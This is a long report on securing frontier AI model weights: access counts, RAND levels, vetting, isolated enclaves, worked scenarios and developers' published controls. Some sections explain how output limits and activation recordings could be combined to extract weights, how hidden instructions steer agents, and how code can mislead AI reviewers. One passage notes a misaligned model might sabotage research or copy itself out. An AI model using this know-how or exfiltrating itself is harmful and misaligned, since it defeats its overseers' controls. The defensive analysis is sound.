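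The logon rule also matters here because a researcher's code might exploit a flaw in the operating system and take over the server, whether the researcher intended this or an intruder inserted the code. If a Tier 0 administrator has ever logged on to that server, the code may find a credential worth far more than the model on that one machine.

### Counting effective readers

An effective reader is anyone who can obtain the weights alone, using only permissions they already have. Effective readers often outnumber the people on the access list, mainly because of how jobs get their permissions.

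A training job may run for weeks, so it usually runs under a service account instead of a researcher's login. The storage system checks whether that account may read the weights, and its access list has one entry for the account, however many people can submit jobs under it. Any of them can write a job that copies the weight files somewhere else, and the storage log will record a permitted read by the usual account.

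Take again the company where 40 people may read the model files. Another 12 cannot read them but can change the access policy, so each could grant themselves access in a minute. A further 25 are on neither list but can submit jobs under an identity that reads the weights. The company has 40 + 12 + 25 = 77 effective readers, nearly twice as many as its access list shows. (If the groups overlapped, the company would count each person once and the total would be lower.)

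Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance of taking over each reader's account in a given year, independently of the others. With 40 readers, the chance of losing at least one account is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. With 77, it is about 54%. Real takeovers are not independent, because one flaw can expose many laptops at once, but a security team that plans for 40 readers when it has 77 will still underestimate its exposure.

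The count also shows which changes help.

| Change at the example company | People on the access list | Effective readers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 77 |
| Remove 20 people from the list, but let them submit jobs as before | 20 | 77 |
| Remove the same 20 and stop them submitting such jobs | 20 | 57 |
| Keep the list, but require a second person to approve policy changes | 40 | 65 |
| Require a second person for policy changes and for the code in jobs | 40 | 40 |

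The mistake in the second row is easy to make. The company halves its access list and reports the reduction to its board, but just as many people can still take the model. Two-party authorization lowers the number of effective readers without taking away anyone's work, because an effective reader must be able to act alone. This works only if the second person actually reads the code, and the earlier arithmetic on tired approvers applies here too.

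A company can find its weights' effective readers by searching backwards from the weights, as an analyst does from Tier 0. It lists every identity that can read the files, everyone who can act as each identity, and everyone who can change who is in either group. The search should cover every copy of the weights, because each has its own readers. RAND warns that researchers may copy weights to a separate server for convenience, leaving untracked copies on the internal network.

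The count of 77 excludes people who would first have to take over someone else's account to reach the weights, such as a help-desk worker who administers a researcher's laptop. Tiers and dedicated workstations are supposed to cut these control paths.

### RAND's limits at each security level

RAND's rules start with ordinary access control and become much stricter at SL3, the first level meant to protect against dishonest employees. Each row of the table adds to the rows above it.

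| Level | Who may have access | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Relevant groups of employees | A log of which account opened the weights and when |
| SL2 | Relevant employees, including the whole development team for the model | A hardware key for each sensitive action, or after a short gap such as 60 seconds; a regular clear-out of permissions |
| SL3 | At most 100 people who can run any code with limited output, 50 who can work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies | No permanent access; two people approve changes to sensitive code; screening every six months |
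| SL4 | The same limits | At least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that handles the weights; much closer checks on people with direct access |
| SL5 | The same limits | Supervised physical access for everyone |

At SL2, RAND already defines a sensitive interaction broadly, to include opening the weights, working on code that can open them, and working on any code or settings that affect the system's security. All 77 people at the example company fall under this definition. The security team also has to track which people, services and processes have access, so it would know about the service account that runs the jobs.

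SL3 removes ordinary read access, so even an authorised researcher has to either work on the isolated network or use an interface that makes the weights hard to copy. The example company's 77 effective readers are within RAND's limit of 100, but the company would still fail SL3 because 40 of them can open the files directly. Each full copy, for instance to set up a new data centre, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

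The 24-hour wait at SL4 gives other people a chance to see and block a change by an intruder who controls both people's computers and could otherwise get it through overnight.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. RAND's limits are looser than the stricter experts wanted, since the three SL3 groups could include 170 different people. RAND argues that safer interfaces ease much of the conflict between security and productivity.

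The risk depends on both how many people have access and what each can do alone. If 30 people can each copy the whole model and each account has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised that year is about 26%. That is too high when stolen weights cannot be recovered. A hundred people who can each extract only a small amount of data may pose less risk than those 30. Reducing the number of people with access still helps, but it doesn't replace removing direct read access.

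### Why training methods are harder to confine

The same researchers also know how the company builds its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a nearly threefold efficiency gain each year, so a stolen method can save a competitor a lot of time.

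A company can put its weights on a few servers and count the people who can reach them, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. A researcher could reveal one in conversation, without using a computer. A written description of a method is also much smaller than the weights. At 400 kilobytes an hour, one of the output limits that RAND suggests for researchers' code, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years, while a three-kilobyte description of a training method would take 27 seconds.

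Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways for an attacker to obtain such knowledge. The experts they consulted considered human approaches highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. People can unintentionally give away a method in casual conversations and conference talks.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main remedy is compartmentalization, which means dividing information, staff and systems so that few people know the whole method. The divisions begin at level 2 of their scheme and become stricter at each level. At levels 4 and 5 they may include isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these restrictions to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does, because they affect much more of people's daily work.

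A company can protect its weights and its methods at different levels. It might aim for level 4 for the weights and level 2 for the methods if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. However, someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

The table of roles does not identify everyone a spy would want to recruit. A researcher who designs training methods on small models may have no access to the frontier weights and no administrative rights, and so would belong in Tier 2, but may still know enough to save a rival months of work.

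### The five sensitivity levels

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their March 2026 draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to withstand the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Under the draft, a company would assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the job's access to protected models and security-critical infrastructure. It would review the level every year and whenever the job changes significantly.

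| Level | Obligations that the draft sets |
|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary company access | Standard non-disclosure agreement; acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | The same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts; restrictions on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Agreement to two-party authorization; notice of travel |
| SenL-5, custodians of the weights | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

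Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At the top two levels, the company also interviews the employee and people who know them. Monitoring ranges from occasional criminal-record checks and account audits at the lower levels to close observation of custodians' work on the most restricted systems.

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and only slightly more often, every 13 months, at SenL-5. Even the shorter interval is more than twice the six months that RAND recommends at SL3 for people with access to weights. The draft relies more on the depth of the checks and on continuous monitoring, which can trigger a new screening early.

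Physical access is stricter. A "Red Zone" is an area where the company stores or processes protected information. Only SenL-5 staff may enter one without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff, must be escorted continuously by a SenL-5 holder. Red Zones cover every place from which people can reach the protected network, including remote offices. Read literally, these rules would require a SenL-4 researcher to have an escort at their own desk. The company would have to promote most of its researchers to the top level or employ many escorts, and neither seems workable.

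The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, which revises one of the draft's rules, may ease this because it ties vetting to unescorted access to weight enclaves, which far fewer people need to enter.

A private company can learn much less than a government when it vets someone. It can use only sources legally open to it, so it may have no way of learning that an applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer. Thiergart and colleagues say companies may need the government's help, and the revised rule sets out two routes. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates and clears staff, which gives the strongest assurance but may require new laws. The other is the five-level scheme, which a company can run itself.

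The first route has become a little more realistic. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a June 2026 US national security memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting staff.

Foreign employees are a harder problem. Just Security also cites a report that US officials considered barring them from frontier models at American companies, but dropped the idea from a June executive order after the industry objected. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard. They also question how much monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in states such as California, where several leading developers are based.

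### Ranking people by trust and systems by control

A sensitivity level reflects how carefully the company has checked a person for a particular job, while a tier reflects what an account or machine can control. Vetting makes Dana less likely to steal the weights, but it doesn't protect against an unvetted intruder who uses Dana's account.

A company that confuses vetting people with securing systems can go wrong in either direction. It might let a long-serving custodian approve weight operations from the everyday laptop they use to open email attachments, because everyone trusts the custodian. Or it might build an excellent Tier 0 but do only a basic background check on the contractor who maintains the scheduler and can run a job as any identity on the cluster.

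A sensible rule is to vet people for the most powerful thing they can control, and not to give anyone access just because they passed. At the example company, the 12 people who can change the access policy would need SenL-5 checks, and the other 65 effective readers would need at least SenL-4. Custodians who approve operations on the weights should not also be able to edit the approval rules, however trustworthy they are.

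Good vetting also fails sometimes. RAND's examples include Robert Hanssen, who spied on the FBI while working there, and Ana Montes, who passed American secrets to Cuba for well over a decade while working in US intelligence. Both worked for agencies that could investigate their staff far more thoroughly than any AI company can.

RAND points out that a spy recruiting an employee can invent an identity to suit the target. An employee who thinks the company is too secretive might help a supposed transparency campaigner, and one who thinks AI is moving too fast might help someone who promises to slow it down. Either employee could answer interview questions about foreign contacts honestly and still pass. Thiergart and colleagues cite the limits of private vetting as a reason to require two people for operations on the weights.

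Colleagues may notice what a formal check misses. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest. This supports giving staff an easy way to report concerns, although in most cases nobody noticed anything.

### AI agents as holders of privilege

An AI agent is a program in which a model plans and carries out tasks, such as writing code and running experiments. It needs credentials to do this, which companies can supply in two ways.

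The quick way to give an agent access is to let it use an employee's account, but every effective reader who does this creates another holder of the same access. If the 77 people at the example company each ran four agents, 308 agents could read the weights in addition to the 77 people. The logs would not show whether an employee or an agent opened a file. RAND's SL2 rule about hardware keys works as badly for agents as for other programs. Either the employee touches the key every minute for the agent, probably without looking at what it is doing, or the company makes an exception to the rule.

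Giving an agent its own service account lets the company identify the agent's actions in the logs and limit its permissions. But anyone who can instruct the agent can use those permissions. If 200 employees can assign tasks to an agent that can read the weights, all 200 may effectively have read access, even if the access list doesn't include them.

The agent may also take instructions from people outside the company. A language model reads both its task and its source material as text, so an attacker can hide instructions in a web page, bug report or code that the agent will read. Under the clean source principle, everything that can steer an agent must be at least as trustworthy as whatever the agent controls, so an agent that browses the open web should not have access to weights.

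Vetting does little for AI agents, since an agent has no criminal record, referees or foreign contacts to check. A company can test how a model behaves, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model may sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the company. They treat this as an insider threat. Their first draft has no measures specifically for it, though many of its defences against states would also help.

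Thiergart and colleagues expect a company close to automating its own AI research to be one of the main users of their draft standard. The draft allows models to write and run experiments without a full human review of the code, but only in confined environments with few privileges, outside the enclaves that hold the weights. The agents therefore have much the same access as a researcher who cannot reach the weight files.

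Agents should not count as the second person in two-party authorization either. Thiergart and colleagues note that attackers can write code to mislead a language model reviewing it. If one agent writes a change to the program that loads the weights and another copy of the same model approves it, a single hidden instruction could mislead both.

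## How would administrators and researchers work with the weights under these controls?

Most of the time, administrators and researchers would send a request or a program to the machines that hold the weights and get a result back, without opening the weight files. This works well for maintenance, because an administrator can replace a broken server without reading what is on it, but less well for research, because researchers constantly write new code and often choose their next step by looking at the last result.

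### Enclaves inside an isolated network

The most detailed public design is the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. In it, a company works on its protected models on a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system. The network can span several sites, including city offices, if each site meets the same physical standards and encrypted links join them. The weight enclaves are smaller, stricter networks inside this one.

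| | Weight enclave | Rest of the isolated network |
|---|---|---|
| Work done there | Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research on protected models | Work that does not need direct access to those weights, including work on less sensitive models |
| Code that may run | Only code the company has tested and signed | Unreviewed code too, in confined machines with few privileges |
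| Interactive coding | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Connections | To the rest of the isolated network, with a hardware limit on outgoing data | To the company's other protected sites |

Signing attaches a cryptographic mark to a program. The enclave's AI chips check the mark and will not run a program that lacks it or was altered after signing. Many researchers explore a model by coding interactively, typing a line and seeing the result before typing the next. Under the draft, they would have to write the whole program outside the enclave and send it for testing and signing before they could run it.

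Each company decides which operations need two-party authorization, focusing on those that involve protected models or their encryption keys. For operations on weights, one of the two people must be a custodian, so two researchers could not approve each other's copies.

The draft also aims to stop cluster administrators from reading weights out of a server's memory. The chips would decrypt the weights internally and deny the host server access to them, even if an administrator had full control of that server. Current chips fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, and that commercial designs are not intended to resist physical attack.

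An AI model that runs its own research stays in the enclave and sends its experiments to the confined machines. An experiment that needs the protected model's weights must still go through testing and signing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar rule that code written by models must run in strongly isolated environments. Tightening security on the company's research systems caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many workloads had still not moved in August 2026.

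### Google's Zero Touch Prod

Google has already removed most direct human access to the systems that run its products, through a programme called Zero Touch Prod. Every change to those systems must be made by automation, checked by software beforehand, or made through an audited emergency route. The programme's tools include the safe proxies described earlier.

In the 2019 talk *Zero Touch Prod*, Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka argued that the risk from direct access grows with the number of people who have it. They assumed 14 engineers for each service, so 100 services need 1,400. If each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage by mistake, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁴, or about 1.4%, for a single team and about 75% for all 1,400 engineers.

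Czapiński and Wolafka also explain how Google estimated that 13% of outages were preventable. Google set criteria for the kinds of outage the programme could affect, applied them to a sample of its written reviews of past outages, and extrapolated to the rest. The estimated savings were well above the cost of adopting the programme.

Google removed direct access in stages. It first monitored all command-line sessions centrally, and later stopped most staff from opening them on production machines. It gave teams with predictable needs narrow tools that do one job and return structured data, and gave proxies to teams that could not predict their commands. Google also audits requests for direct access to find out which tools are missing, so that fewer people need to request it in future. An AI developer could do the same with requests to read weights.

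Czapiński and Wolafka, drawing on Google's experience, point out that checking where a program came from does not stop an engineer from bringing back an old version with a known security flaw. The old version would still have a valid signature, so a company protecting model weights has to withdraw approval from flawed versions as well as approve new ones.

If a proxy goes down, Google's engineers can request temporary membership of the groups that have direct access. At an AI developer, this fallback could give engineers emergency read access to the weights, so it would be safer to leave the weights unreadable until someone repairs the proxy.

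### Replacing a failed storage node

Suppose a company keeps three copies of a one-terabyte model spread across 20 storage servers, or nodes, so each node holds about 150 gigabytes. One node fails, and Dana has to replace it.

If the company gives Dana read access, Dana activates a storage role for four hours, copies the missing data to a new node and opens a few files to check them. During those hours, an intruder who controlled Dana's session could copy the whole model. The log would show the expected activity, a storage administrator reading weight files during a repair.

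But Dana doesn't need to read anything, because the storage software can rebuild the missing data from the other copies without decrypting it and check each block against a stored fingerprint. In the job-based design below, Dana only asks for the repair.

| Step | Device and identity | Approver | Permitted action | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Dana's storage account on a privileged access workstation | Sam, another storage administrator | Retire one named node | Ticket, node number, reason |
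| Entry | Badges of a technician and two custodians | The custodian in charge of the room | Open one rack within a two-hour window | Door and rack logs, names |
| Installation | The new node's built-in hardware identity | A signed program that checks the node's startup software | Join the storage system | Result of the check |
| Rebuilding | The storage program's own account | Covered by Sam's approval | Copy encrypted blocks to the new node | Blocks copied, source and destination |
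| Expiry | The access system's own account | None needed | End Dana's permission and lock the rack when the job finishes or the window closes | Closing time, serial numbers of the old drives |

The two custodians are there to satisfy the draft's escort rules. The old drives should not leave the area intact, even though their data is encrypted.

Google already uses several of the physical measures. It opens locked rack enclosures only to staff with a valid reason, and only for a limited time. It also encrypts stored data, disables spare ports and watches for tampering. If a rack door alarm sounds and a machine's case opens, Google's systems can wipe sensitive data from the exposed machines and disconnect the rack from the network. A company that copied this would have to register each repair in advance, or the technician could set off these defences.

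This is the easiest of the three tasks to do without read access, because the repair takes much the same work either way.

### Collecting a model's activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input. Interpretability researchers record them to work out how the model represents an idea or reaches an answer. Suppose Lena, a researcher, wants activations from one layer of a protected model for 10,000 prompts.

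Suppose a researcher named Lena gets read access to the weight files for eight hours. She loads the model in an interactive notebook and records whatever looks interesting. This is convenient because she can change the experiment after every line, but the same access lets her save a copy of the entire model with one line of code.

Researchers already do some of this work remotely. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes software that turns an experiment into a graph of linked operations and sends it to remote servers that host the model. Each server applies the graph to its own slice of the model, and the researcher gets back only the values they asked to save. Researchers use the system to study openly published models, so there was no need to stop them from saving the weights. A version for an enclave would need strict rules on what a job may save.

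*eDIF* (2025) reports on a European pilot of the same method. All the participants wanted to keep using it, though limited bandwidth sometimes delayed their work. They worked mainly with small models, so the pilot is only modest evidence that the method would suit frontier research.

Lena's experiment might run as follows.

| Step | Device and identity | Approver | Permitted action | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
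| Preparation | Lena's research account on a workstation in the isolated network | None | Try the experiment on a less sensitive model | Version of the code |
| Request | The same account and workstation | A researcher from another team and a custodian | Run this version once, on one model, with at most 400 megabytes of output | Code, prompts, limit, both approvals |
| Run | A temporary account on enclave servers | Covered by the request | Use the weights in memory and write to one results folder | Operations run, data written |
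| Release | A signed program at the enclave's edge | A custodian, if the output differs from the request | Send out the declared results | Copy of the results, Lena's running total |
| Expiry | The job scheduler's own account | None needed | Delete the temporary account when the job ends, or after 12 hours | Time of deletion |

If each prompt produces one list of 16,384 numbers at two bytes each, the results come to about 328 megabytes. At one megabit per second, the limit used in the earlier example, they would take 44 minutes to leave the enclave. The draft also requires prompts from outside the company to wait in a separate staging area until software has screened them for hidden attacks.

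An intruder on Lena's workstation can steal the results and submit other experiments in Lena's name, but cannot open the weight files. However, Lena has to plan the experiment in advance, and has to submit another job after seeing the results if Lena wants to look at a different layer.

How long that takes depends on what the company counts as code. If it tests and signs every experiment separately, Lena may wait a long time for a small change. It could instead sign the program that runs the graphs and treat each graph as data. This would be much faster, but a flexible enough graph can do almost anything that code can, so the company would have to show that no permitted combination of operations leaks the model.

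### Repairing a stalled training run at night

Training can stall without an error message when one faulty machine leaves thousands of others waiting for it. Tom is the engineer on call.

Tom wakes up and requests an administrator role from his laptop at home. A sleepy colleague approves the request because the training run is losing money every minute. Tom activates the role and opens a command line on the training servers, where he can read anything in memory, including the weights.

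Under the draft's physical rules, Tom could not work from home. The rules also ban wireless devices in guarded areas, so he could not confirm a command on a phone the way Google's engineers do. The company would need a wired device for confirming commands, and qualified staff on site all night.

Software can often make the repair without Tom. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that stalls made up 9.9% of the incidents recorded over three months in the training systems of ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. One stall took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand.

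ByteDance's software looks for signs of a stall, such as ten minutes without network traffic. It then compares what the programs on each machine were doing when they stopped. Most healthy machines look the same, so it removes the whole group containing the ones that differ and restarts the run with spares. A group might contain eight machines, of which only one or two are faulty. Wan and colleagues accept removing healthy machines because finding the exact fault would keep thousands of other chips idle for longer.

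In two reported production runs with 9,600 chips each, automatic removal of machines after explicit errors accounted for 73.1% of resolved incidents in one run and 56.8% in the other. The comparison method resolved another 24 stalls and slowdowns across the two runs. Neither kind of repair requires anyone to read the weights.

| Step | Device and identity | Approver | Permitted action | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
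| Detection | A monitoring program with its own account | A custodian, when the company signed the program | Collect a list of what each machine was doing | Lists and times |
| Automatic repair | A repair program with its own account | As above, for up to 16 machines | Swap in spares and load the last saved copy of the model | Machines removed, copy loaded |
| Request, if the run stalls again | Tom's on-call account on a guarded workstation | The custodian on duty | Run one named test, or return to an earlier signed version | Command, reason, approval |
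| Work | A safe proxy that runs the command for Tom | Covered by the request | Return the test result, without opening a command line | Full output |
| Expiry | The proxy's own account | None needed | Cancel the approval after one use, or after 30 minutes | Entry for the morning review |

Tom's tests do not need the real weights either. When ByteDance suspects a machine of making silent calculation errors, each machine can run one training step on a reference model with preset weights and a fixed input. Any machine that gets a different answer is faulty.

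### Debugging that needs a live session

These designs work best when someone has already built a tool for the problem. New faults often come from new code, and training code changes frequently. In the shorter of ByteDance's two runs, which lasted a month, engineers restarted training 31 times to change the code or data. The draft requires testing and signing every new version of the code.

ByteDance usually holds non-urgent changes until the next failure, or for up to 24 hours, which would leave some time for review. An urgent fix at 3 a.m. is harder to review, so Tom's safest choice may be to return to an earlier version and leave the fix until morning. In the two runs, 26 of the 300 resolved incidents ended with a return to older code. A company that withdraws approval from flawed versions therefore has to keep at least one older version that is safe and can continue the run.

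Sometimes an engineer has to try something, look at the result and try again. Google allows for such cases with an exception for a few infrastructure teams, and keeps a full transcript of emergency sessions. The draft's ban on interactive coding in enclaves has no similar exception.

One alternative is to reproduce the fault outside the enclave. This can be difficult because some faults appear only at full scale, and engineers sometimes have to take over an entire production cluster to find them (Xi, Lao and colleagues, 2026, *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale*). Xi and colleagues built a system that runs the real training program on a few chips while software imitates the communication of all the others. It can imitate up to 8,192 chips using fewer than 1% as many, and its estimates of the time per training step were off by 0.58% on average.

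Engineers could presumably use such a system with made-up weights to study timing and memory faults. Made-up weights would help less with faults that depend on the real ones, such as a model suddenly getting worse halfway through training. For those faults, Tom could request averages and error counts from tools the company signed in advance. If that were not enough, a live session with a custodian watching seems a reasonable exception, provided it is rare and the hardware limit on outgoing data stays in place.

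### Approvers who cannot judge research code

Sam can easily tell whether Dana should replace a storage node. Even without the fatigue of approving many requests, Lena's reviewer has a much harder job, because a strange calculation might be a new research idea or an attempt to steal the model.

Many steps inside a model multiply a list of activations x by a matrix of weights W to produce a list of outputs y = Wx. Recording x and y is normal interpretability work. But if a job saves both for enough different tokens, anyone with the saved data can arrange the lists as columns of matrices X and Y and calculate W = YX⁻¹. If each list has 16,384 numbers, 16,384 suitable tokens are enough to recover W, apart from rounding errors. A researcher could request such a job without mentioning weights, and a competent reviewer could easily approve it.

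The reviewer can judge the amount of data more reliably. At two bytes a number, the two sets of activations take up about 1.07 gigabytes, twice as much as the matrix they reveal. Lena's limit of 400 megabytes would stop a single job from releasing enough to recover the matrix this way, but three jobs together could. The company therefore has to add up what each person has taken out over time. Google's proxies similarly limit the rate of requests partly to stop engineers from collecting user data in bulk.

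The company needs to limit the total data leaving the enclave as well as each person's total, because small amounts add up. Fifty researchers who each take out one gigabyte a month together remove 600 gigabytes a year. An intruder who controlled all their accounts could hide more than half of a one-terabyte model in that amount.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest two technical defences against such combinations of innocent-looking steps. The chips could run operations only in an approved order, or only in larger bundles that someone has already checked. Both seem better suited to training, which repeats the same steps millions of times, than to research that changes every day. The draft leaves open whether either is practical for interpretability work.

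### Outputs large enough to carry the weights

The hardware limit on outgoing data relies on the weights being much larger than anything people legitimately need to take out of the enclave. If they aren't, the company needs other controls, according to the draft.

Lena's first experiment meets this condition easily. But if each prompt had 1,000 tokens and she wanted activations for every token, the results would grow to 328 gigabytes, a third of the size of the model, and would take 30 days to send out. The sensible solution is to analyse the activations inside the enclave and release only charts and statistics, which requires good analysis tools there. Participants in the European pilot, for example, wanted remote support for dictionary learning, a method that looks for recurring patterns in large collections of activations, but did not have it.

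AI agents could strain the limit even more. If a company ran 10,000 of them, each producing 100 tokens a second at about four bytes a token, they would send out four megabytes a second, or a terabyte in less than three days. A limit high enough for that traffic would give little protection by itself. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the models' intermediate reasoning inside the enclave, or releasing only high-level plans for less capable models to carry out. If reasoning made up 90% of the text, keeping it inside would mean the agents took about 29 days to send out a terabyte.

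An intruder would still have to disguise the stolen weights as ordinary answers, and monitoring software might detect this. But state intruders have stayed in networks for years, so 29 days is not long. In a 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep serving models to users at all at this level of security. The draft does not yet give a figure for the limit.

The limit also affects training across several sites. Each enclave has to be in one building, and enclaves may not connect directly to one another over a network. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across sites infeasible, though they suggest that some kinds might work with one delivery of updates a day. The drives could hold a full copy of the model, so the company would need to keep the decryption keys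 away from the couriers and have two people account for every drive at both ends.

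## What have AI developers put in place so far?

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they restrict and monitor access to their model weights, and both moved many engineers to security work in 2026. Anthropic has published far more detail. Its staff need a second person's approval to open the weights, and their access ends automatically. But Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently withstand the most capable state attackers. Nearly all of this comes from the companies, and outsiders have publicly checked very little of it.

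### Anthropic's controls in May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's levels do not match RAND's SL1 to SL5. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main measures out of more than 100 new security controls.

An employee who needs access to weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access then expires. This combines just-in-time access with two-party authorization, so stealing one account should not be enough to open the weights.

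How well this works depends on details that Anthropic left out of the report, such as how long the access lasts and how many people may request it. It also matters whether the second person approves one named action or everything the employee does until the access ends. If the approval covers everything, an intruder on the employee's computer can wait for an approved session, as the intruder on Dana's laptop did.

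Anthropic's laptops run only approved programs. The company claims only that this and its security software block "less sophisticated malware", which is believable. It had also begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. It described these limits as preliminary and expected to lower them until a thief would struggle to copy a model unnoticed.

Some changes to sensitive code needed extra reviews. Anthropic used Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files. Thiergart and colleagues warn about code written to mislead an AI reviewer. That risk applies here, though using Claude mainly on less sensitive files reduces it.

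About 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range the company had expected to need. This figure measures effort and is weak evidence of results.

External auditors reviewed the early design of Anthropic's programme and suggested important improvements. Anthropic also held several security certificates that require audits, but the certificates do not test defences against an intelligence service. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, so the controls evidently had gaps at launch.

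### Whom ASL-3 was meant to stop

Anthropic designed ASL-3 to withstand criminals, activists, terrorist groups, corporate spies and states that attack many organisations at once. It excluded from this aim about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, and state programmes that target Anthropic in particular.

Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the threats that ASL-3 is meant to stop. It distinguishes them from "basic" insiders by their access, not their skill. A sophisticated insider has access to systems that process weights or can request it for a limited time, while a basic insider has no such access and cannot request it. Nearly all of the 77 effective readers at the example company would be sophisticated insiders, though the two-party rule would still hinder them.

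This exclusion dates from 14 May 2025. Before then, the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic made the change because it mainly feared large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, than through theft by one of a fairly small number of employees.

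One critic argued publicly that the exclusion was much wider than it looked. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run data centres that host Claude, so some of their staff and executives can reach machines that process its weights. These companies also have their own AI businesses, and Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage. The critic estimated that the exclusion would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people if the companies' staff counted as insiders, when most readers would have expected 50 to 100. The critic thought a theft was unlikely, with about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year.

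Anthropic employees replied that the policy put this threat out of scope, and that ASL-3 protections applied in cloud environments as well as the company's own. One of them doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights, and said the main concern at this level was individuals or small groups of terrorists. The same employee did not know why the definition referred to systems that process weights, when authorised access to the weights themselves seemed to be what mattered. They offered to push for a clearer version.

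The critic seems right about the wording, since cloud staff can be as powerful as Tier 0 administrators even if they aren't authorised to open the weights. Anthropic's defence is reasonable for the danger it had in mind. But a state that wants the model for itself could recruit one of these staff, so a developer worried about states has to count them.

### Anthropic's policy and controls in 2026

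Anthropic has since stopped defining future security levels by lists of controls, which it found too rigid. In its July 2026 policy, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The policy calls for security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can dramatically speed up AI research.

However, SL4 is only a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. The company argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It promises to delay its work for this purpose only in limited cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model.

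The policy also recommends that, for models that speed up research this much, even malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, should not be able to cause a catastrophe. This is much stricter than ASL-3, but it too is a recommendation for the industry.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began a large security effort in early April that took priority over other work. It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and required internal services to verify one another's identity. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before going back. Most had done so by early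 summer.

Anthropic was sensible to include automated accounts, but it gave no count from before or after the change. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it removed most of the standing access or only the part that was easiest to remove. The National Security Agency's reduction after the Snowden leaks is equally hard to check.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives a fuller list of controls. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the 186-page document, counts ten that protect weights. Several date from 2025, such as two-party approval and hardware keys. The list also includes:

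- a fresh login every hour for privileged cloud accounts
- restrictions on where in the cloud weights may be stored
- network rules that reject privileged operations from unapproved locations.

The last of these resembles the advice to let servers accept administrators only from dedicated workstations, although checking for an approved location is a weaker test than checking for an approved machine. Requiring a login every hour limits how long a stolen session is useful. But at ten gigabits per second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes, so the login rule also needs a strict limit on outgoing data. Anthropic redacted its caveats to six of the ten controls, and the public version does not identify which six.

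In May 2025 Anthropic said that it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. It may well have done so, but its August 2026 report again excluded them, along with states that use chains of previously unknown flaws, from the attackers Anthropic claimed it could stop.

Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect. It is adding computing power from several providers whose security varies, and models are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes off other ways to obtain a model's abilities, for example by making it harder to train a copy on the model's answers.

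Some people outside Anthropic's security team can check these reports. The policy requires the company to show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request an outside review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

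### Anthropic's plans for isolated networks

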